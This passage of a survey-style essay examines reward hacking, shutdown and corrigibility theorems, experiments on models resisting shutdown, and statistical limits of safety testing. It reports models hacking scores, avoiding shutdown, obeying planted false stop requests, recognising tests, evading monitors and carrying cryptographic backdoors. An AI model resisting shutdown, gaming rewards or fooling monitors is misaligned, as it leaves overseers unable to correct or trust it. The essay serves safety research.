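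Skalse and colleagues accept that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking, and that their definition may be too strict. But they also write that rewards learned from people's judgements are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it, as the table shows. The inference fails the tolerance test because their definition counts any loss of true reward, however small. Their advice to check a trained policy before deploying it is still sensible.

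The result also depends on which policies are available. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, its owner values the rooms equally, and its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can't randomise, this proxy is unhackable, because no combination that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

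Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of at least two distinct policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that isn't constant must either match the owner's preference between them or reverse it. A network whose weights have limited precision can represent only finitely many policies, so the theorem can apply to it. But the proof starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't know how to write down.

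We need experiments to learn how often reward hacking happens. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards for nine settings, and the trained agents exploited the flaws in five. Language models do this too. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded partly for the length of its reasoning. With enough training, the model padded its reasoning with repetition, and a penalty for repetition reduced the problem.

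Also in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested this might be partly because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. The theorem can't predict such a difference, because under its definition an imperfect score is hackable whether or not a model can read the code.

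### Paying an agent to stop

If a system has learned the wrong goal, its developers will want to switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what goal would make an ideal agent cooperate. They wanted an agent with a shutdown button to meet five requirements:

- It shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent the pressing.
- It doesn't try to cause the pressing.
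- It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a separate utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 units and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can give up 1 of those units to trick its operators, either lowering the chance of a press to 10% or raising it to 90%. The table shows the average utility of each choice.

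| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will accept some loss to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if it values shutting down too little, and will accept some loss to get the button pressed if it values shutting down too much. An agent that badly wants to shut down might do harm to make its operators press the button.

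In the middle row, the right value removes both incentives, so the theorem does not rule out every agent. Stuart Armstrong, a coauthor, developed this into a method called utility indifference, which keeps the two values equal. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its button working. The requirement about building other agents is even harder to meet, and it runs into the Löbian obstacle if the agent has to prove in advance that its successors will obey. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements, but they had not proved that none exists.

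### Thornley's conditions

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three more general theorems, which don't assume that the agent maximises a utility function. In the basic setting, an agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent which prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one which prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one. It has six conditions:

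- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it prefers.
- It doesn't mind a shift of probability between prospects that it values equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about everything else that happens.

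This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about staying on. The Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two prospects, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values them exactly equally, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. People often have incomplete preferences. Somebody who can't choose between becoming a teacher and a nurse usually still can't choose when the nursing job pays £100 more.

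Thornley illustrates the theorem with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If a short life with three facts ties with a long life with two, the agent must prefer a long life with three facts to that short life. So each short life can tie with at most one long life. This means the agent has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

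The basic setting ignores any sacrifice that tampering requires, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences will sometimes make that sacrifice if it is at all patient, meaning that it sometimes gives up a little now for more later. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Thornley argues that useful agents have to be patient and care about small differences in results, so making an agent more useful tends to make it harder to shut down.

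Thornley goes through the conditions and asks which ones a useful agent could violate, much as Dardashti recommends for theorems in physics. He doesn't conclude that safe, useful agents are impossible.

### Caring about the request

The condition about tampering is an obvious candidate. A nurse who wants to finish a task may still go home when the ward manager tells her to, because she thinks ignoring the instruction would be wrong. She is useful, patient and able to plan, so an argument that no useful agent can behave this way would fail the overreach test. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the same point with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

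Thornley objects that nobody knows how to train this attitude reliably. "Tampering" is a complicated concept, and developers can't yet tell whether a network has learned to dislike it in general or only to dislike the examples in its training. Thorstad replies that an agent doesn't need perfect values to stop when people urgently warn it of a catastrophe. This is reasonable for agents that care somewhat about people, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has learned to care only about its task, which is the case a shutdown button is meant for.

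Thorstad also argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, and the owner knows which. Acting at once and switching itself off are both worth 0 on average. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average, because the owner will stop the plan only if it is harmful. A robot that wants what the owner wants therefore won't disable its off switch.

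*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error in the robot's reward can remove that incentive. For example, if the robot is wrongly certain that the plan is good, it learns nothing from the owner's objection. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even when it shares the human's goals and the human is rational. The AI may have seen something the human hasn't, and expect the human to stop a good plan by mistake.

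### Dropping complete preferences

Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent would prefer some lives to others of the same length but have no preference between lives of different lengths. If it could choose freely, it would pick a length at random and then do its best in that time. Under some further conditions, it would never accept worse results at every length just to change when it shuts down.

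To train this behaviour, developers give the agent the same task many times and lower the reward for any length it has already chosen often. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks on larger sets of grids and to four small language models. After training, the language models varied their choice of length far more and nearly always did the best available work for the length they chose.

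The researchers then gave the language models a new kind of problem. In one example, a model drafting a speech will score 3 if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late. It can take time away from the speech to make a late shutdown more likely, but the scores then fall to 1 and 8. This raises the average score from 5.45 to 5.90, but makes the speech worse whether the model shuts down early or late. A model with no preference between early and late shutdown should refuse. The table shows how often models in the main test accepted lower scores to influence when they shut down.

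| Model | After ordinary training | After training for incomplete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The new training made the models pay less often, as predicted, but they still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers. The rate fell further, by between 17 and 27 percentage points, on problems where paying brought only a small gain. The models chose between written options, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave if they could really interfere with their shutdown.

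Thorstad objects that such agents would be less useful. Even when pressing a button on the grid would extend the game and make many more coins available, an agent trained this way ends the game early about half the time. The main measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that have the same amount of time. Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful when the time of shutdown is uncertain, as it is in ordinary work. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested that claim.

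Other researchers accept that an agent will have a preference about shutdown and try to choose a safe one. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of shutting itself down, but letting it do so only after it has done useful work. If it escapes its operators' control, it should shut itself down instead of causing harm. The drawback, which Soares and colleagues identified, is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down sooner. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

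### Nayebi's five scores

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result, about agents that maximise a single reward. In the agent's world, switching off earns nothing from then on, the reward mistakenly counts some catastrophes as slightly good, and tampering with the reward makes every later step earn more than twice the largest normal reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward makes an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world of this kind.

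Nayebi's alternative scores the agent separately on five things, in order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights differ so much that good work on the task can never make up for failing to wait. In a game with one round, every optimal agent then waits for approval, leaves the switch working, and tells the truth.

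The two results are compatible, even though Nayebi's design adds its scores into one weighted total, because the one-round game has no way to tamper with the reward and the total gives the most weight to obedience. The guarantee follows fairly directly from the design, since an agent that scores highest by waiting will wait. The difficulty is teaching a network these scores. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning cause only a small probability of failure, but in the one-round version the error has to be small for every possible course of events, and training examples cover only some of them. Nayebi acknowledges that the remaining problem is the ordinary one of generalising from data. In another 2025 result, Nayebi shows that alignment inherently takes more computation as the number of objectives grows, which is a reason to keep the list short.

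The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate these requirements. This result has the same limits as Rice's theorem because it covers arbitrary agents over unlimited time. Nayebi shows that auditors can efficiently check an agent's safety over a fixed number of steps.

### Optimal policies and power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This matters for shutdown because an agent that has shut down has no options left. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021, and its theorem became one of the main formal arguments that advanced AI would seek power.

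Suppose an agent can either shut down at once or carry on and choose one of three other final states, and the four final states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. The proof for more complicated environments also works by rearranging rewards. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours the other state, and a larger set of options allows more such swaps.

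Turner and colleagues' theorem guarantees that at least half the rearrangements favour keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises this to three-quarters for one small example and suggests that it could be far higher elsewhere. For example, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

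"Most reward functions" here comes from a count that gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, as in Wolpert's theorem about learning, so it doesn't mean most of the reward functions that developers would write. Someone who wants a coffee machine to switch off after making a cup will choose a reward that favours switching off, no matter how many other rewards don't. The theorem is more relevant if developers don't know what goal a system has learned, but even then it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each possible goal.

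It is also a theorem about optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, described optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents". Turner soon became much more sceptical, arguing in a 2022 essay that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the trained network need not try to obtain it. He later wrote that he sometimes imagined retracting the paper on optimal policies so that it would stop misleading people about what reinforcement learning produces. The mathematics is correct, but he objects to the premise linking it to trained networks.

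In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to supply a better premise. They assume that training gives an agent some reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation it has met, and that all such functions are equally likely. They place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these other states turns a function that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. If there are many such states, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

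Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This objection seems right, because networks apply what they have learned to new cases, but it doesn't show that they will apply the right lesson. An agent that has always earned its reward by finishing tasks could learn to stop when asked or to finish the task no matter what, and we can't tell which by counting reward functions.

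### How models respond to shutdown

In tests, some models avoided being shut down, but clearer instructions reduced or eliminated this behaviour. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in 2026, in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested by giving clearer instructions.

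Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. The models had a task to finish, and the researchers had not at first told them that shutting down mattered more. An agent with a fixed desire to keep running would not have changed its behaviour so much after one sentence. But the results don't contradict Thornley's theorem, which is about what an agent does if it prefers to stay on. The instruction may have changed what the models preferred. Grok 4 usually ignored a direct instruction until the researchers made it stronger, which is still worrying.

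*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on newer models. The researchers inserted requests to stop into records of software work and gave the models a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers had earlier run smaller versions of the two task-based tests without the check. In a separate test, also without the check, they hid false requests in files the models would read. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

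| Model | Failed to stop, with the check | Failed to stop, without the check | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some failures to stop therefore probably reflected caution about who was asking. A model that obeys every message containing the word "stop" is easy to sabotage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of the false requests. In the command-line tasks with the check, the most common stated reason for continuing was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures).

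Other failures look more like what the theorems describe. In 22% of the failures on those tasks, the model put its task ahead of stopping. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed that one request was genuine but still postponed stopping because its finished work was "unsubmitted". These are the models' stated reasons, which may not be the real causes. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of all failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

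Biyani and colleagues note that they tested whether models comply with a shutdown request, not whether models try to prevent one. A model that talked its operator out of ever making the request would get a perfect score. Thornley's First Theorem is about preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, so low rates of resistance in this test are only indirect evidence against the behaviour it predicts. The models also had only the goals their tasks gave them, and a model with a harmful goal from training might resist more.

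### Whether training produces ideal agents

None of the systems in these tests is an ideal agent. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 0.9% of the programming tests and 11.7% of the command-line tests, though the requests were the same. Cullen and colleagues had to rerun their experiments on language models because some of the earlier results partly reflected the order of the options. The order would not affect an agent with stable preferences. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also often settles on a policy that isn't the best available.

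Training may still move systems closer to the ideal. In the experiments by Cullen and colleagues, ordinary training made all four language models more consistent in their choice of shutdown time and three of them slightly more willing to pay to influence it. For example, the rate at which Qwen3-14B paid rose from 81% to 87%, while the rate for Gemma 4 12B stayed at about 98%. The networks that collected coins ended up choosing the same length every time. This is what we would expect from Thornley's argument, since the ordinary reward was higher for better work and more time allowed better work.

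Commercial pressure probably pushes in the same direction. Customers want agents that finish long projects and recover from setbacks, which requires patience and consistent aims. But customers also want agents that stop when told to, and developers can reward that too. The experiments with incomplete preferences show that a different reward can weaken at least one of the theorems' conditions without much loss of quality on the tasks tested.

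The theorems are therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for predicting what a given model will do. Thornley's conditions, for instance, suggest testing whether a model becomes more willing to accept losses to avoid shutdown as developers train it on longer tasks.

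## Statistical limits on testing and the claim that tests cannot show a system is safe

Developers rely mainly on tests to find out whether a model will resist shutdown, leak secrets or help criminals. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and people now say much the same about AI. If "safe" means that a system will never fail, they are right, because the next case could always be the first failure. But few products have to meet that standard. A more useful question is how low a failure rate tests can establish, which we can answer with elementary statistics.

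### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a tester tries it on n cases picked at random from those that will arise in use.

1. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. Find the p for which this probability is 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this p the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.
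3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 tests without a failure, and supporting a claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 4.7 million tests to support the one-in-a-million claim.

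The rule helps in interpreting perfect scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but the number of trials limits how low we can conclude the new rate is. No failures in 30 trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, and no failures in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

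### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers encountered this limit long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for a single failure.

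They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to about 16 months. The exception partly applies to language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies side by side. Three million short conversations are practical to run, but three million software projects that each take a day are much less so.

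*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has, so the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

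Requirements of this kind are so strict because small risks add up. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

The best-known recent calculation, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were about as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,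 or about 400 years for the same fleet.

The same report shows where testing works well. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury are enough to show that a self-driving car does no worse. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, so testing could realistically provide evidence about injuries but not about deaths.

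### Why the argument applies to AI systems

The rule of three doesn't depend on how a system works, so it applies to neural networks as well as autopilots. It already allows for a small error rate, and its bounds matter in practice. If a developer ran 54,000 realistic tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 18,000, so a product that handles ten million tasks a day could still fail more than 500 times a day.

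The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, which is rarely quite true. When these assumptions fail, the tester is usually too optimistic. Ten thousand rewordings of one question reveal less than ten thousand different questions, users think of things that testers did not, and attackers deliberately look for a model's worst cases. False assumptions therefore usually strengthen the pessimist's conclusion here, although they usually undermine it elsewhere.

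Passing every one of a set of deliberately difficult tests may justify more confidence than the rule allows. To calculate how much more, the developer has to know how much harder the tests are than ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, builds some of its tests from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The tester also has to recognise a failure, which is easy when a car crashes but hard when a coding agent adds a subtle security flaw. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible since their first paper, and that doubts about whether the testing software judged the results correctly had therefore become more important.

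The argument passes the overreach test if its conclusion is modest. The fact that bridges and airliners work is consistent with the rule, which implies only that a short run of clean tests could not have established their reliability without other evidence. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will almost certainly carry 30, so engineers can learn about thousands of ordinary lorries from one heavy load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity. A program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that seems no more demanding than the rest.

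### When a model can recognise a test

Testers also assume that a system behaves in tests as it would in use. Many recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame somebody for a crime, but chose not to publish the full results because the model so often remarked that the scenarios were tests.

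A model may not write down everything it has recognised, so for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for evaluation awareness in the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of that work, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. In 6.5% of individual conversation turns, these signs were present but the model did not mention a suspicion in its text. It mentioned one in 1.1% of turns. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a later OpenAI system card, which reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

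A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use. But suppose, as the worst case, that it passes every test it recognises and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise give information about real use, so n in the rule of three must count only those tests. The table shows what three million tests without a failure would establish.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
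|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 30% | 2,100,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 0 | No bound |

If a model recognises about 30% of tests as tests, this weakens the evidence only slightly, provided the remaining tests are typical. According to the summary, Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to understand the model's behaviour in unusual cases reasonably well. But the remaining tests may not be typical. An invitation to blackmail an executive looks more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does, so a model may recognise most of the tests for the gravest harms.

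Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after testers told them they were in a simulation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after these incidents.

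#### Models that no test can tell apart

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to the last row of the table. They showed how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in any model. The altered model checks whether one part of its input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the developer wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find any input on which the two models differ.

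Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a saboteur can plant a backdoor in a model such that a tester could run a billion clean tests and learn nothing about it. The theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything like the signature check that triggers this backdoor. In the simplest version, anyone who reads the code can see the check, so the backdoor is hidden only from people who test the model from outside. For some restricted types of model, the same researchers designed backdoors that even a full inspection of the weights would not reveal.

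### What other evidence can add

The statistical limit applies when failure-free tests are the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a strong conclusion about reliability needs either a very long record or strong prior beliefs, which must themselves have a basis. A proof that a program never opens a certain file is one such basis, but formal verification cannot yet be applied to the behaviours that worry people most in large language models.

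A developer's record of safe models gives limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the probability that a method's next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), if all n previous products succeeded and the observer began with no opinion about the method. After ten safe models, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, but developers usually advertise new models as different.

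Inspecting a network's internals can reveal things that its outputs do not, as the measurements of evaluation awareness show. Anthropic's card on Claude Mythos Preview also describes experiments that inhibited the model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves worse after this change, its ordinary test results probably overstated how well it behaves. If it behaves no worse, the result is some reassurance, provided the researchers found the right representations.

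#### Layers of protection

Combining safeguards can achieve a reliability that nobody could demonstrate for one alone. Suppose that 3,000 clean tests show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. Researchers then stage 3,000 examples of misbehaviour, and a monitor catches them all, so it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that fewer than one task in a million ends in undetected misbehaviour, after 6,000 tests instead of three million.

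This calculation is valid only if the staged misbehaviour resembles the real kind. Butler and Finelli describe why this assumption can fail. In one experiment, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for everybody. A monitor that is itself a language model may likewise miss the cases that misled the model it watches. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

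These problems weaken the case for layers but don't remove it. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, designers following British guidelines for nuclear power could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed greater reliability, they had to add separate protection. Limiting what an AI agent can do without approval similarly means that the agent no longer has to be extremely reliable.

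#### Learning after release

Deployed systems produce far more evidence than any test programme. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to an engineers' mailing list accepts Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Evidence accumulates even faster for AI products. A service that handles ten million tasks a day completes three million in about seven hours. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and can use the failures it catches to make corrections. But the people who supply this evidence bear the risk. Monitoring after release therefore works for errors that a company can detect and fix, but is a poor way to discover whether a system will cause a catastrophe.

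### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers normally record a harmless answer only as a pass, but researchers can often use a language model's token probabilities to calculate how likely a harmful answer was. A one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer is a warning, even though a tester who tried the prompt once would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues forecast failures that a small test would miss. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt in a sample and found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the sample grows. By extending this trend, they could predict the highest probability among up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing power-seeking actions.

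In work presented the same year, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce particular tokens, with true rates as low as one in a billion. Their most accurate method searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then adjusted the estimate to account for that search. A second method extrapolated from the network's internal values. Both did better than ordinary random testing, but the models had at most four layers. The researchers also had an exact definition of the inputs and of the output they were looking for, and nobody has such a definition for harm.

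OpenAI's forecast for GPT-6 Astra is closer to ordinary use. The company simulated how the model would handle more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Tests based on real work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests, and the comparison is informative about fairly common problems. But by the rule of three, 54,000 tasks are too few to establish a rate as low as one in a million.

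Forecasts of this kind extend a trend, and Butler and Finelli warned that a trend which fits at ordinary failure rates may not continue at extremely low ones, where no practical experiment can check it. Their example was a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% per input as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued to the reliability an aircraft needs, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts because they extrapolated only as far as they could later test, but such forecasts could still be wrong if a model behaves differently once it has recognised a test.

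### People, copies and shared faults

Nobody can give such guarantees about people either. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers far less than 275 million miles. Candidates also know they are being tested and drive more carefully than usual. Yet societies license drivers, surgeons and pilots, so it would be unreasonable to ban every AI system that tests alone can't show to be reliable.

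The comparison is less reassuring than it appears, because examiners know a great deal about people before the test begins. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so the death rate among human drivers is very well known, and a new driver is like earlier ones in most respects. A new AI model may differ from its predecessors in ways nobody has discovered yet.

People's faults are also largely independent. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a one in 1,000 chance of some dangerous misconception. On average one doctor will have it, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If a hospital system instead uses 1,000 copies of one AI model, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of the misconception, the average number of faulty advisers is still one. But there is a one in 1,000 chance that all of them are wrong, and then none of them would notice the error.

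Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches had reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T had installed the same faulty software update in all 114 of its long-distance switches. When one switch restarted after a minor problem, its messages triggered the fault in neighbouring switches, and the failures spread through the network for about nine hours.

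Copies also have advantages, because every hour that one copy works is evidence about all the others, which is not true of doctors, and a correction can reach every copy on the same day. These advantages are greatest when a fault appears in a few places first. A company can make that more likely by releasing a new model to a small share of its users and keeping the old one available, and a hospital can do so by having a different model or a person check the most important decisions. Neither precaution helps much against a fault that appears everywhere at once, such as a reaction to a date or news event that no test included.
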